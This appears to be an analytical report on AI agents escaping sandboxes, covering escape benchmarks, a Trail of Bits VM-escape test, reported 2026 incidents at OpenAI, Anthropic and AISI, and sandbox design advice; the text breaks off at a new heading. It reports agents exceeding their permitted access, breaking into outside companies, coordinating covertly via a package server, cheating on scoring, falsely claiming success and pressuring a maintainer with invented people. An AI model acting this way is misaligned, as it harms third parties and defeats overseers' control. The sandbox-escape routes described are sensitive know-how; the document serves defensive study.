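They also assumed that only a few people would need to deal with the AI directly, and that a laboratory could screen and train them. Even so, they regarded persuasion as a serious risk. In an informal experiment, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked people playing its gatekeeper into letting it out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others repeated the result. Both sides were human, so these results are weak evidence of how persuasive a model would be. But untrained users now deal with agents directly, and coding agents routinely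 request their approval to run commands. A user who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

The advice on tripwires and layers has held up better. A tripwire stops the AI when it detects something suspicious, such as code running where it shouldn't, so a failed attempt can prevent further ones, as in the monitoring example. The paper warns that developers may ignore or disable tripwires that raise too many false alarms. It also recommends combining dissimilar mechanisms, so that a single flaw doesn't defeat them all. If an agent has to get through two layers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a reachable flaw, its overall chance of success is at most 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one layer. The benefit is smaller if the layers share code.

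### Models do not create the flaws

A common reply is that a model can only find mistakes that people have already made. Defenders can use the same models to find them first, and every fix lowers q, which an attacker can't make up for with more attempts.

The reply is most convincing for companies that search their own code. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software as the year before, while third parties published 1.6 times as many. They infer that code owners have so far gained the most from the new tools. Google's Chrome team took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general.

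Defenders also benefit when separate searches find the same flaws, because fixing the flaws from one search then removes those an attacker would have found. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* quotes a worker who sorts incoming reports as saying that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, waves of nearly identical reports arrive within days. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that, before such tools, others rediscovered only about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days each year. The drawback of this overlap is that an honest finder can no longer assume a flaw will stay secret while developers fix it.

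The reply is weaker where finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of the reports that large programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 per cent of more carefully selected ones. The programmes also differed in other ways, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. Lbath and colleagues have so far seen no sign that the supply of old flaws is running out. Operators also need to know which components they run, and the Trail of Bits engineer had never heard of one of the libraries that the agent attacked.

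The amount of exposed code matters as well. In the Trail of Bits test, the same agent failed to escape from a Firecracker microVM, although the engineer thought it might have succeeded with more time. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) is therefore too broad in concluding from the test that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work".

Finding and fixing flaws also does nothing about access that the operator has granted, or about a user who approves a harmful command.

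## How often do agents escape in tests?

Most escape tests put an agent in a sandbox that the testers have deliberately weakened, and measure how often the agent gets out. The result estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds when a flaw exists. It doesn't measure the chance that a real sandbox has a flaw, because the testers made sure that theirs had one. A success rate of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of all agents could escape an ordinary sandbox.

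In August 2026, a security firm and a hosting company each ran a more realistic test, using systems that nobody had deliberately weakened. The firm tested one machine and the company held a contest, so neither produced an escape rate, but both found new flaws.

### Eighteen weakened containers

AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, the set of container tests that Marchand and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Each of its 18 tasks gives the container a different deliberate weakness, and a hardened virtual machine acts as the host.

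Eight of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as privileged mode or access to the container engine's control socket. The other ten are flaws with CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024, including the runc flaws CVE-2019-5736 and CVE-2024-21626. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional who knows container escapes, and two others checked the ratings. Tasks at the two easiest levels would take less than half an hour. The hardest would take one to two hours, so the benchmark doesn't measure the research needed to find a new flaw.

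In the first round of tests, each model had five runs at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Each of the two succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

The results depended sharply on difficulty, which the overall scores don't show. Six of the tasks involve the simplest mistakes (levels 1 and 2), seven are at level 3 and five involve the hardest flaws (levels 4 and 5). Opus 4.5 escaped in 44 of its 90 runs (49 per cent). It escaped in 14 of the 35 runs at level 3 (40 per cent) and in none of the 25 at levels 4 and 5, so the other 30 escapes must cover all 30 runs at levels 1 and 2. By the statistical method that Marchand and colleagues use, no escapes in 25 runs is still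 compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent.

A later version of the paper gives Opus 4.5's result as 56 per cent. The paper calls this a share of "samples", meaning runs, but the figure doesn't fit the number of runs. It would fit if the model solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once. The share of tasks solved at least once can be much higher than the share of successful runs. A model that succeeds in 40 per cent of its runs at a task has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. The 49 per cent figure is the better guide to a single attempt, and the 56 per cent figure is the better guide to what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts.

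### Every task solved by April

Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Less than five months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once. For comparison, Marchand and colleagues note that the best scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking tasks, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10 to 82 per cent.

Some of the improvement may have come from a higher token limit, since the newer models could use 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the earlier limit. The table's success rates for those models are calculated from their failure counts, assuming that each model completed all 90 runs.

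| Model | Token limit per run | Successful runs | Failures in which the sandbox stopped responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None reported |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% | 15 of 32 |
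| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% | 14 of 14 |

The crashes usually came early in a run. Mythos Preview failed only when its sandbox broke, so its 84 per cent success rate partly reflects how easily the sandbox broke. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That is reasonable for a test of escapes, but some crashes took down the whole virtual machine, not just the container. An equivalent crash on a shared server would cause an outage for every customer.

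### Success and token budgets

Across all the tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues worked this out by checking how many runs would still have succeeded if stopped earlier.

An agent's average success rate can rise steadily with its token budget even if its chances on each weakness jump from almost nothing to near certainty at one point. For example, if one weakness takes about 10,000 tokens to exploit, another takes 100,000 and a third takes a million, each tenfold increase in the budget adds one more success. An operator who sees an agent fail with 100,000 tokens therefore cannot use the average trend to predict what it would do with a million.

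Newer models followed the trend on easy tasks until they succeeded every time. Their success rates on harder tasks levelled off largely because of the crashes, so the results don't show whether a larger budget would have helped. Money was not much of a limit in the first round, where many runs cost around a dollar each.

Marchand and colleagues also tried telling models which weakness their container had. With budgets under 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, which suggests that the need to find the weakness held them back at first. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. An attacker who knows a sandbox's flaws can therefore make some models much more effective by sharing that knowledge, and a list of unpatched flaws that an agent can read might do the same.

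### Low scores from models that gave up

GPT-5.2 scored only 27 per cent, far below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Their transcripts also support the explanation that it was less willing to do the task. In 92 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped making tool calls before it had used up its budget, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early. About 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs contained language resembling a refusal.

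The difference between being unable to escape and refusing to try matters when using such scores to choose a sandbox. A model that cannot escape is safe in that sandbox whatever its instructions, but one that refuses might try if the request were worded differently. The testers had already encouraged cooperation by telling each model that it was working for an ethical security company and had permission to do whatever the challenge required.

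Other models falsely claimed to have succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87 per cent of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per run. These claims did not affect the scores, which depended on the text of the hidden file.

Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their results show that capable agents reliably find a serious configuration mistake, and that the best can also exploit old kernel flaws. The tests didn't include a well-configured container on a patched kernel, so the recommendation also depends on the assumption that real containers often have mistakes or missing patches. That is fair for a hastily built prototype, but less so for a service with a security team.

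### One virtual machine, three rounds

Trail of Bits tested GPT 5.6-Cyber on an ordinary development computer with an AMD processor, in the kind of virtual machine that the firm's engineer would normally use as a sandbox. To succeed, the agent had to read a file on the host. After each round, the engineer updated more of the host's software.

| State of the host | Where the flaws were | Result |
|---|---|---|
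| Missing a published kernel fix | KVM (Januscape) | The host froze after about an hour |
| Every update that Debian 12 offered | libslirp, a library that gives QEMU guests network access | Escape |
| QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from the latest source code | QEMU, libslirp and KVM | Escape |

The agent escaped twice, although Trail of Bits counts three escapes. The third is from the first round, when the agent wrote an exploit for Januscape that only froze the host. The engineer had no doubt that the agent would have made it work with some revision, and the later rounds make that plausible. The agent may have had existing code to start from. Trail of Bits states that no exploit for Januscape was public and that the agent had to build its own, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reported public demonstration code in July, and the agent could download material from the internet.

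In the second round, the agent combined two libslirp flaws. Only one had a CVE number, so an operator who followed security announcements would not have known about the other.

The final escape used four flaws. Three were new, one each in QEMU, libslirp and KVM. Linux's developers had already fixed the fourth, also in KVM, but the fix had not reached the Debian kernel that the engineer had kept. A newer kernel would have broken this combination, but the agent might have found a substitute, since it discovered several other flaws that it didn't need. One of those, in QEMU's display code, was useless only because the virtual machine ran without a display, which is a reason to remove features that a sandbox does not use.

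### How the set-up helped the agent

The agent ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine over the network. The engineer set it up this way because failed attempts were likely to crash the guest. The engineer accepted that this made cheating possible and planned to check any successful attack for cheating. Starting on the host may also have made it easier for the agent to learn about the software it was attacking. An agent confined to the guest might have had to infer or guess those details.

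This position also let the agent carry on after causing a crash, because the engineer restarted the computer. In SandboxEscapeBench, a crash ended the run.

The engineer had also turned off the Linux kernel's defences against processor flaws such as Spectre, which made the host weaker than most. However, the agent found its hardware attack too unreliable and succeeded by other means. Success against Januscape would have depended on nested virtualisation, which many operators can turn off.

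The test involved one engineer, one model and one computer, so it cannot show how often such escapes would happen elsewhere. It does provide a counterexample to the common assumption that a virtual machine with its updates installed will contain a capable agent for as long as needed, since the one on this computer did not.

### The Firecracker result

The engineer then tested the same agent against Firecracker. The agent again froze the host, using kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, but did not escape. The engineer called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". One failed attempt is limited evidence for that claim, although the result is consistent with Firecracker's much smaller set of devices.

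Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* describes a later escape by different attackers, who used the PwnEscape flaw to get out of a Firecracker microVM and run code as root on the host. The flaw was in the host's networking code, not in Firecracker, and it already had a fix, so the escape doesn't show that an up-to-date Firecracker host is vulnerable to the same attack.

### Vercel's million-dollar contest

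PwnEscape came out of a contest that invited anyone to attack a commercial sandbox. Vercel (2026) ran the contest from 18 August to 1 September and set aside up to $1 million in prizes. Before the contest, the company's chief technology officer had used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it studied the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, a program that searches for flaws by feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs.

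Contestants could win by breaking the boundary around the microVM, either by reaching the host or by reading, changing or crashing another customer's sandbox. They could also win by defeating the firewall that Vercel runs on the host, either by sending data to a forbidden destination or by obtaining credentials that the firewall keeps out of the sandbox. Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside the microVM, but it excluded attacks that only escaped the container, because it does not rely on the container for security and assumes that customers' code may already control the guest's kernel.

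Vercel offered $1,000 to $50,000 per report and reserved the maximum for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. It required a live demonstration and paid nothing for flaws identified only by studying code. Reports with the same underlying cause counted as one.

According to pwn.ai's account, PwnEscape was the only finding rated Critical in Vercel's final tally. The firm's researchers found the underlying flaw within three days. They demonstrated only the memory leak on Vercel's live service, and kept the crash and the takeover to their own machines. Trying either on the live service would have put other customers' sandboxes at risk, so the fact that they didn't is only weak evidence that the attack would have failed there. Still, the contest did not establish that anyone could take over a Vercel host.

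PwnEscape was also the joint work of people and a model. The Hacker News quotes Yibelo as saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine", within a harness that kept track of ideas, failed attempts and results over long sessions. People chose the direction of the research, challenged the model's conclusions and tested the promising ones on real kernels. The result therefore shows what a skilled team can do with a model, but not how much the model would have achieved without the team. The Trail of Bits agent, by contrast, needed little guidance.

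It is also hard to tell from a contest how often attacks fail, because people who find nothing have no reason to report it. One Critical finding in two weeks could mean that Vercel's sandbox is strong, or that few people with the right skills took part. Either way, the finding mattered outside the contest because many other providers rely on the same Linux code. Vercel notified other affected companies before the flaw became public.

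Besides PwnEscape, pwn.ai submitted a report of a way around the firewall's network restrictions. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes another flaw in Vercel's network filter, which the security start-up AIR published in October. A mistake in how the filter handled digital certificates could let an agent send data to destinations outside the approved list. When Vercel announced the contest, it had warned that agents do not need to break out of the virtual machine if the operator has overlooked a network path.

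### Results on simulated cyberattacks

AISI also has models carry out simulated cyberattacks. These tests measure related skills but do not require the model to escape from a virtual machine.

Results on such tests have improved faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. This implies almost sixfold growth a year, up from less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

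The Decoder also reports that a new version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations. Published escape scores are likely to become outdated as quickly, so they probably understate newer models' ability to escape the same sandboxes.

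## How have agents got out in real incidents?

Unlike the models in the escape tests, the agents in the incidents that laboratories have reported from their own work had not been told to get out. They were trying to complete other tasks, mostly hacking exercises, and went outside their sandboxes because doing so seemed to help. Most of them left over the network, without breaking the boundary between the sandbox and its host.

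OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes an early case. The model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The target's container had failed to start, so o1 could not do the exercise as intended. But a configuration mistake let o1 reach the control interface of Docker, the container engine, and it used this to get the flag without attacking the target. It stayed inside the virtual machine that ran the exercise and harmed nobody. OpenAI considered this benign troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gathered extra access once its original goal proved impossible.

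Broken or impossible tasks also preceded most of the incidents of 2026, which involved much more capable agents.

### The package proxy at OpenAI

The most serious incident began in OpenAI's research environment, where agents in training and evaluation ran their code in containers. Many of these containers had no direct internet access and installed software packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, so it was the permitted route between those containers and the outside world.

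The cryptographer Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that agents began probing for a way onto the internet around April. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August supports a slightly later date. An agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory on 20 April, but the first recorded attempt to reach the internet was on 8 May.

That agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the documents through Artifactory, leaving a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the package server into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because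 OpenAI had given many containers the same Artifactory credentials.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send their own requests through Artifactory's internet connection, and they posted what they learned to the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run got out by another route. Their sandbox allowed filtered web access, and they found login tokens that users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to set up a relay on the site.

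In late June, agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, used another unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. Their heavy use of the server brought it down on 4 July.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

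After the outage, responders found signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it without the shared credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and reported it to JFrog. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached those leaders.

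The rebuilt server went into service early on 6 July, and less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through it again. The agents also set up a new message board in a form the new restrictions did not block.

### From a test to another company's servers

Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their ExploitGym tasks. On 10 July, one found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers. They gained root on at least one, collected credentials for internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted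 about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, investigated with two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Greenblatt, 2026), which is a short time to examine so many agents.

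The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained their flags by cheating. But some had read the benchmark's public paper and code, which require a model to exploit the intended flaw as well as obtain the flag, so they kept looking for proper solutions. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check whether a model had used the intended flaw. The tasks themselves were also a cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

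Training may have encouraged the behaviour too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed and exploited their environment when their tools failed, and sometimes received rewards for it.

The message board weakened the separation between sandboxes by letting agents use credentials and methods that others had found, and adopt their aims. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because they were outside its task, but did so after another posted "GO". Others read the same board and refused to take part.

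Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI, according to Scientific American, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

### The research cluster

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, according to the technical report's timeline, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. At 15:59, they used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container running Artifactory and gain root on its host machine. They also gained administrator control of the cluster of machines that supported the agents' sandboxes. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Much of the damage to the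 cluster therefore came after OpenAI's tools had detected the agents.

Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without fixing the kernel flaw, which had been public for weeks. A kernel update would have blocked that escape from the container, but it might not have protected the secrets, which the agents read more than an hour before the escape, according to the same timeline.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files, and it disclosed its role the next day. That first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and attributed the agents' internet access to a zero-day in the package proxy. The August report added that agents had first used Artifactory to reach the internet 54 days before responders began shutting the evaluations down.

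OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of agents in training and evaluation. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood, after using hindsight to make them better at detecting such behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the evaluation continue.

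### An exercise with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and nobody had set up a boundary to block it.

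Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The third model, an internal one, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

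The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, three months before the search.

Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had described their targets as simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with added signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent that has been told it is in a sealed simulation therefore still needs to be isolated from real systems.

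Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that the systems were simulated, but they caught the other incidents.

The later assessment also describes a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

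OpenAI's models had used the same testing environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of these models attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. It also reports that Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents at other laboratories. A mistake by one supplier had exposed several customers' tests.

### Internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise inside virtual machines. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

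The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this was due to human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The agents used a permitted connection for purposes that AISI had not thought to forbid. None tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems, and AISI stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. As at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes found a way to cooperate. One left public messages on GitHub, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

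Enterprise DNA describes a smaller incident at OpenAI that also involved GitHub. A model was told to post its results on Slack, but the instructions in its task environment pointed to a public GitHub repository. In under an hour, the model found a flaw in the sandbox's network restrictions and submitted a proposed change to the repository. OpenAI withdrew the proposal and paused use of the model. The company said earlier models would have stopped at the restriction and returned to the user.

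Less is known about a case at Google, which Green says "coaxed" its Gemini model into attacking some websites. That sounds more like a deliberate test than an escape.

### The September pause

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI also tightened its network controls, but on 20 September another agent got around them.

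One agent was asked to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and was meant to work from a stored copy of the web. According to *OpenAI stoppt erneut* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent's search tool found nothing useful, and a proxy blocked the agent when it tried to use public search engines. The agent then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that looks up the network addresses of websites, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

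Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had still detected the problem far sooner than in July.

Within a week, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it said in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

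OpenAI's pause in training came hours after a separate disclosure about agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, and that others reposted public information from the financial regulator elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's agents did not appear to have disclosed anything confidential. They had been searching the websites as part of their work, so these cases concern the use of permitted access, not a failed sandbox.

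### Routes out

The table groups Irregular's exercises together because they shared a testing environment. Each delay starts at the first known access unless the table gives another starting point.

| Incident | Sandbox | Route out | Detection | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Container in a virtual machine | Misconfiguration | OpenAI's own evaluation | Not reported | None |
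| OpenAI's package proxy, May to July 2026 | Containers without direct internet access | Permitted network path with unknown software flaws, then exposed credentials | Staff observations and several alerts | 54 days until shutdown began | Break-in at Hugging Face, with loss of credentials, code and some private data |
| OpenAI's research cluster, July 2026 | Container running Artifactory | Stolen credentials and a known kernel flaw | Monitoring alert | About 5½ hours from alert to start of shutdown | Administrator control of the cluster and 956 secrets read |
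| Irregular's exercises, from January 2026 | Exercise network meant to be offline | Misconfiguration | Mostly searches of old records | Up to about seven months | Break-ins at several organisations, and malicious code run on 15 systems |
| AISI's exercise, July 2026 | Virtual machine with internet access | Permitted network path | Alert about Tor traffic | About three days, then under an hour to contain | None found |
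| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | Sandbox with a stored copy of the web | Misconfiguration in DNS filtering | Monitoring, within 15 minutes | A further 2½ hours until the run stopped | Unauthorised use of a public chatbot |

### Does misconfiguration explain them all?

If every incident came down to a configuration mistake, careful operators could avoid them all. *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how people applied this reasoning to the OpenAI incident. The package proxy was the test environment's only way out, so they concluded that an operator who left no way out would have no problem.

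Misconfiguration explains the o1 case and Irregular's exercises, and it seems to explain the gap in September. At the package proxy, agents instead used several flaws that were unknown to OpenAI and JFrog. The best evidence that misconfiguration was not the cause there is the failed repair in July. OpenAI had removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could make, but the agents then got out through a different flaw. The research cluster is a third kind of case, because the kernel flaw was already public and OpenAI had not updated the affected machine.

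Configuration still affected how much harm the flaws did. If each container had used its own credentials, with no permission to write to shared storage, the agents would have found it harder to pool their discoveries. If Artifactory had been able to contact only a short list of package registries, the flaw that exposed its internet connection would have been much less useful to the agents.

Agents need some connections to do their work, and an operator needs to know in advance which ones are safe. Counting any connection that an agent later misuses as a misconfiguration could defend the claim, but it would not help the operator decide. That definition would also cover AISI's exercise, where the connection worked as intended and the mistake was in judging what the agents would do with it.

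### Virtual machines and their hosts

None of these incidents involved an escape from a virtual machine to its host. The closest case came on 9 July, when two of OpenAI's agents separately gained root in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, apparently after getting out of their containers. When one of them tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead.

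The escape on 19 July was from a container to the machine running it. That machine may itself have been virtual, as machines in cloud clusters often are, but OpenAI describes no attack on a hypervisor beneath it. Agents also took control of a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform or isolation.

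Stronger virtual machines would therefore have prevented little of the reported harm. On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring microVMs for all workloads in the affected research environment. A microVM protects the host's kernel but does not close gaps in DNS filtering, such as the one an agent found two months later.

The absence of such escapes is also only weak evidence that virtual machines can hold today's agents, since Trail of Bits' agent reached its host when instructed to. The agents in these incidents had easier ways to reach their goals and little reason to spend hours attacking a hypervisor. As operators close off those easier ways, an agent with an impossible task will have more reason to attack the hypervisor.

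## How should an agent sandbox be built and run?

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a private repository. The agent must install the project's packages, run the tests, edit the code and return a patch (a file that lists the lines to add and remove). The repository and the packages may contain hostile code or planted instructions, and the agent may try to get around any obstacle, as agents did in the incidents of 2026. The harness runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model.

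The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026 in response to several such incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and to write down what is outside its task.

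Some tasks don't need an agent. Guidance led by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), which the NCSC helped to write, recommends considering lower-risk solutions for repetitive work (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). For example, a script can update version numbers every week. An agent is a reasonable choice for finding out why a test fails, because that takes more judgement.

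Clear instructions help keep an agent from taking actions that nobody requested. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which found that deleting the statement of authorised scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of such actions from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. But the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone, and a planted instruction can contradict the operator's. The measures below therefore have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

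### The machine

The NCSC grades the isolation of computing resources on a scale from no isolation, where the agent runs alongside other workloads, to dedicated hardware. The design for the repair job is close to the top of the scale, because the agent runs in a container inside a virtual machine, on a host that the company uses only for agents.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | What stays open |
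|---|---|---|---|
| Container inside the guest, with the agent as an ordinary user | Direct control of the guest's kernel and devices | Some packages need root to install | Flaws in the guest's kernel |
| Virtual machine around the container | System calls to the host's kernel | Memory and start-up time | Flaws in KVM, the monitor and the host's networking code |
| Few virtual devices | Attacks on devices the job never uses | No display, USB or graphics processor for tests that need one | The virtual disk and the channel to the proxy |
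| Nested virtualisation off | Attacks on KVM's nesting code | Tests that start virtual machines fail | The rest of KVM |
| A copy of the repository instead of a shared folder | Access to the developer's other files | Copying time, and no live view of the edits | Secrets in the repository itself |
| A host with nothing else of value | Theft of unrelated data after an escape | Hardware that sits idle between tasks | Other agents' tasks on the same host |

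The inner container is useful because the KVM flaws of 2026 generally required root or control of the guest's kernel, and an agent that starts as an ordinary user needs another flaw to get either. But coding agents often have to build and run their own containers. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that doing this inside a container requires elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation. Docker's product instead gives each agent a private Docker engine inside a microVM. If the repair job's tests need Docker, the company can do the same, but the virtual machine then has to provide most of the protection.

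Making a shared folder read-only stops an agent from changing the files but not from disclosing their contents. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to leave out or clean before sharing a folder, such as those containing cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and private keys. Old versions of a project may also contain passwords since removed, so the harness should copy only the current files unless the agent needs the history.

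None of these measures depends on recognising dangerous commands. Many agent tools try to do so with denylists. Rashidi describes a study that tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A denylist may prevent accidents, but it cannot work as a boundary because a shell offers too many ways to express the same action.

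### Getting packages in

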